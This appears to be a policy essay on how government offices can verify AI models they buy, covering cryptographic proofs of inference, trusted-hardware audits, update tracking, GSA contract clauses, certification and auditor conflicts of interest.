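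That judgement already looks dated. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports proving a 4,096-token sequence from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. The proof still takes more than 40 times as long as running the model. Solberg works for the company that built the system, but the company has released the code, so others can repeat the measurements.

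Sable is fast, but it doesn't hide the model's weights. A vendor that used it for a secret model would leak the weights after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits models whose weights are already public. It also proves the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic can give slightly different results from one run to the next. In Solberg's test, the whole-number version's top choice for the next token matched the original's 86 per cent of the time. An office would have to use and test the whole-number version, since the original's test scores might not apply to it.

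Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and handles a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, each proof checks only one token, and the system doesn't check sampling, the random choice among possible words that most chatbots make. *FlashProve-Next*, a follow-up by an independent researcher, Song (2026), aims to prove responses from commercial services without changing how the provider runs them, and to keep hidden instructions and reasoning secret. Its main reported proof took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

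A vendor can save time by proving only part of a model's calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every intermediate value but reveals only those along a path through the model. Committing takes a few thousandths of a second, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an earlier system, but the proof is larger, and any one check could miss an error elsewhere in the model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits in which nobody wants to rely on trust, and sampling for a constant stream of decisions. A benefits office could use full proofs for the acceptance test and for any decision that reaches a tribunal, and random checks for the rest.

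### Tests in secure hardware

If both sides are willing to trust a hardware maker, they can avoid most of the cryptographic cost. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area within a computer. It encrypts its memory, so the machine's owner can't read or alter what happens inside, and it can sign a statement about which program it is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to run a test that neither side has to reveal to the other:

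1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and the test data.
2. The sealed environment starts from published software and signs a statement of what it has loaded. Both sides check the signature.
3. The model's owner uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted program and data.
4. The environment runs the test and signs a record that ties the score to hashes of the model, the program and the data. The record goes into a public log.
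5. When people later use the model in another sealed environment, it checks the model's hash against the log and signs each answer.

This would be safer than handing test data to the vendor, which OMB allows US agencies to do, because the vendor would never see the cases.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The sealed environment ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 on a graphics processor. Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors, and sealing the environment roughly doubled the cost. At these rates, testing 3,000 summaries of 500 tokens each would cost an office about $87 and take more than nine days. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with the same protection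 to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times the normal price.

The researchers had to compress the model to fit it into the environment. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on a general knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on the graphics processor. Under their scheme, a vendor could test the compressed copy and sell the original, using a signed record that the copy came from the original. The record would be accurate, but the two models would behave differently, so an office should insist on a test of the model it will use.

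Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, which in this prototype was Amazon. Researchers have broken into such environments. Running the test on several makers' hardware would make a false result harder to produce, but a single faulty device could leak the model or the test data.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* applies the idea to individual decisions, where an applicant or appeal board needs assurance, rather than a safety regulator. A refused claimant could use such a record to confirm that the approved model processed the claim, but not that the refusal was right.

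### A valid proof of a poor test

Proofs and sealed hardware show that a particular model produced particular scores on particular data, but not that the data were suitable. A vendor could prove that its fraud model wrongly flagged none of 3,000 typed, complete claims, and the office still wouldn't know the model's error rate on poor scans. South and colleagues concede that such evidence is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Waiwitlikhit and colleagues warn that their method doesn't protect against someone manipulating the training data.

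The proof also doesn't check whether the answers used to score the model are correct. If investigators wrongly recorded some honest people as fraudsters, a vendor can produce a valid proof that its model agrees with those records. A proof about the model doesn't cover the system around it, either. Michigan's fraud system appears to have accused people partly because it failed to import all their records. A proof would have confirmed that the program applied its rules correctly to the incomplete data.

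A vendor could prove ten test results and publish only the best, so unreported runs need a separate remedy. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the test cases, keeping them sealed until the test, and requiring the vendor to publish the score, whatever it is.

### When an update makes old results lapse

Both methods identify a model by its hash, which changes whenever the weights do. This is too strict a test of whether old results still apply, because even a trivial correction to the weights produces a new hash. It is also too lax, because the model may behave quite differently after the office rewrites its instructions or connects it to a new database, even though the hash stays the same.

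The EU's AI Act uses a legal test instead. A provider has to assess a high-risk system before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of applying this test with a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system on new data every night for about a month, adds fairness rules and changes the explanations. Hospital engineers also change it. Accuracy stays about the same, and the provider says it is still the same system. Many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

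Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if it has the same function, has to meet the same requirements (for accuracy, fairness, explanation and so on), and meets them to the same degree. By this standard, the triage system probably became a new one when the provider added fairness rules, unless the original documents had provided for them. The standard also applies to whether two systems are equivalent at a given moment. In Ferrario's other example, a vendor charges airports more for one of two border-control systems because it runs faster. Officials consider the systems equally accurate and see no benefit in the extra speed while passengers are queuing anyway. The faster system is a different one if the documents list speed among the requirements; otherwise, the officials have a good case for paying the lower price.

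The proposal clarifies what the two sides are arguing about, but it would be hard to apply as it stands. Ferrario compares degrees by combining all the requirements into a single level of trustworthiness, so someone has to choose the weights. If a system had to keep exactly the same level to count as the same system, every small fluctuation would also create a new one. Ferrario presents the work as a conceptual aid, not a tested procedure. He is right, though, to advise providers to state a system's purpose precisely enough to test and report its performance in a standard form.

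A benefits office can learn a lot about an update to an AI system by running the old and new versions on the same claims, even without knowing the right answers. If the versions agree on all 3,000 randomly chosen claims, the office can be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that the update changes fewer than 0.1 per cent of decisions on similar claims, and most of the earlier test results should still apply. If they disagree on 12, caseworkers only have to investigate those 12 to learn whether the update helped. This comparison requires the vendor to announce each change and keep the old version available for a while, so the contract needs to require both.

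### Rights to test in US federal contracts

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, has been writing such promises into a standard contract clause. Its March 2026 draft gave the government the right to run automated assessments, required notice of changes and provided for simultaneous access to the old and new models, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). Industry objected to the draft's breadth, including its ban on foreign AI components. In June, GSA published a narrower version that protected trade secrets from its documentation requirements, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

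GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, effective 19 October. It is a deviation from GSA's existing regulation, and MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that formal rulemaking will follow. The government may run automated assessments of a language model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time (FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes the text). If a system works in stages, for example by searching documents before it answers, the contractor must provide an audit trail and a summary of the recorded steps, though the summary doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

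A right to test is valuable because an agency that forgot to ask for one may be unable to get it later. But the clause has a large gap for high-stakes decisions. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that it applies only when the government is buying a system in which a language model is a "material feature". A fraud model built from decision trees, like Rotterdam's, would fall outside it, so the office would have to negotiate its own right to test the system most likely to stop someone's income.

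Many contractors build their products on another company's model. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that these contractors may be responsible for meeting the clause even when they don't control the model, and will depend on its maker to tell them about changes. When choosing subcontractors, they can rely on existing audits and certificates as evidence of due diligence. An agency that wants to know how often a system fails should ask what the auditors and certifiers measured.

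An agency also needs the skill to use its rights. In March 2026, GSA and NIST's CAISI agreed to evaluate AI tools together before agencies deploy them. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that CAISI will help GSA select and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work, and that both plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. This could spare a small agency from hiring its own specialists. GSA did not answer FedScoop's question about whether it would publish the assessments. If it keeps them private, claimants' lawyers will not be able to use them, though agencies still will.

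### What a certificate covers

An agency without specialists can also rely on an outside firm. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. Some of those companies check their own systems or sell tools for doing so. Independent firms make up a relatively small part of the market, and the department acknowledges that they face many barriers. It forecasts that the market will grow to £18.8 billion by 2035, but only if barriers to wider AI adoption come down. More spending on assurance wouldn't by itself mean that the results were reliable.

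A certificate's value depends on what the certifier examined. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, division of responsibilities and procedures for dealing with risk. A vendor certified to this standard has shown an auditor that it manages AI in an orderly way, but nobody has necessarily measured the false positive rate of its fraud model. To certify a product, the certifier would have to test a particular version for a particular use against a pass mark, then decide which updates make the certificate lapse.

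A management certificate still has some value, though it would be a mistake to treat it as a test result. A vendor that records its changes and investigates complaints is more likely to notice a fault, and those procedures will apply to next year's product as well as this year's.

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, want certifiers to go further and examine what happens to people after an organisation starts using a system. They compare the AI market to the used-car market in a famous economic argument, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay extra for a good one, so honest sellers lose out. Publishing more information may not help, because a company that documents its product's weaknesses gives critics and competitors something to use against it, while a company that keeps quiet avoids this. An independent certificate could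 reward the more careful company.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues explain well why the market needs outside checks, but the certificate they want would be hard to produce. It would require evidence that a system does good as well as avoids harm. For a benefits office, that would mean finding out whether claimants received the right money sooner than they would have without the system. Only a trial or a careful comparison of offices could establish that, and the result might not apply to an office with different staff. Certifiers would be tempted to check documents instead, which costs less.

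### Who pays the auditor

The vendor usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that fails too many systems may lose business to a more lenient rival. Even if every auditor is honest, a vendor may be able to keep hiring new ones until one passes its system. If five auditors each have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing a bad system, and their mistakes are independent, a vendor that hires them one after another has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one pass, and can then show customers only that report.

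Finance has the same difficulty and relies on law to limit it. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts auditors' conflicts of interest, a public board sets common standards for them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission helps enforce the rules. Casper and colleagues suggest that AI auditing could borrow from this system. When they wrote in January 2024, AI audits had no widely adopted norms, and companies that had volunteered for outside audits had mostly allowed only black-box access. Without a legal requirement, they argue, developers have strong incentives to keep access this limited.

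Government testers don't depend on vendors for their income, but they may face other pressures. GSA and CAISI hope their joint evaluations will speed up the adoption of AI as well as make it more secure. An official whose department has promised to introduce a tool by the spring may find it awkward to report that the tool doesn't work.

Sealed hardware can stop an auditor from altering a score, but an auditor who wants to please the vendor can still choose easy test cases. It would be better for the agency or a regulator to select the auditor, and for the vendor to pay into a common fund. The vendor would also have to register each audit before it begins, so that an agency could see any failed audits as well as the ones that passed.
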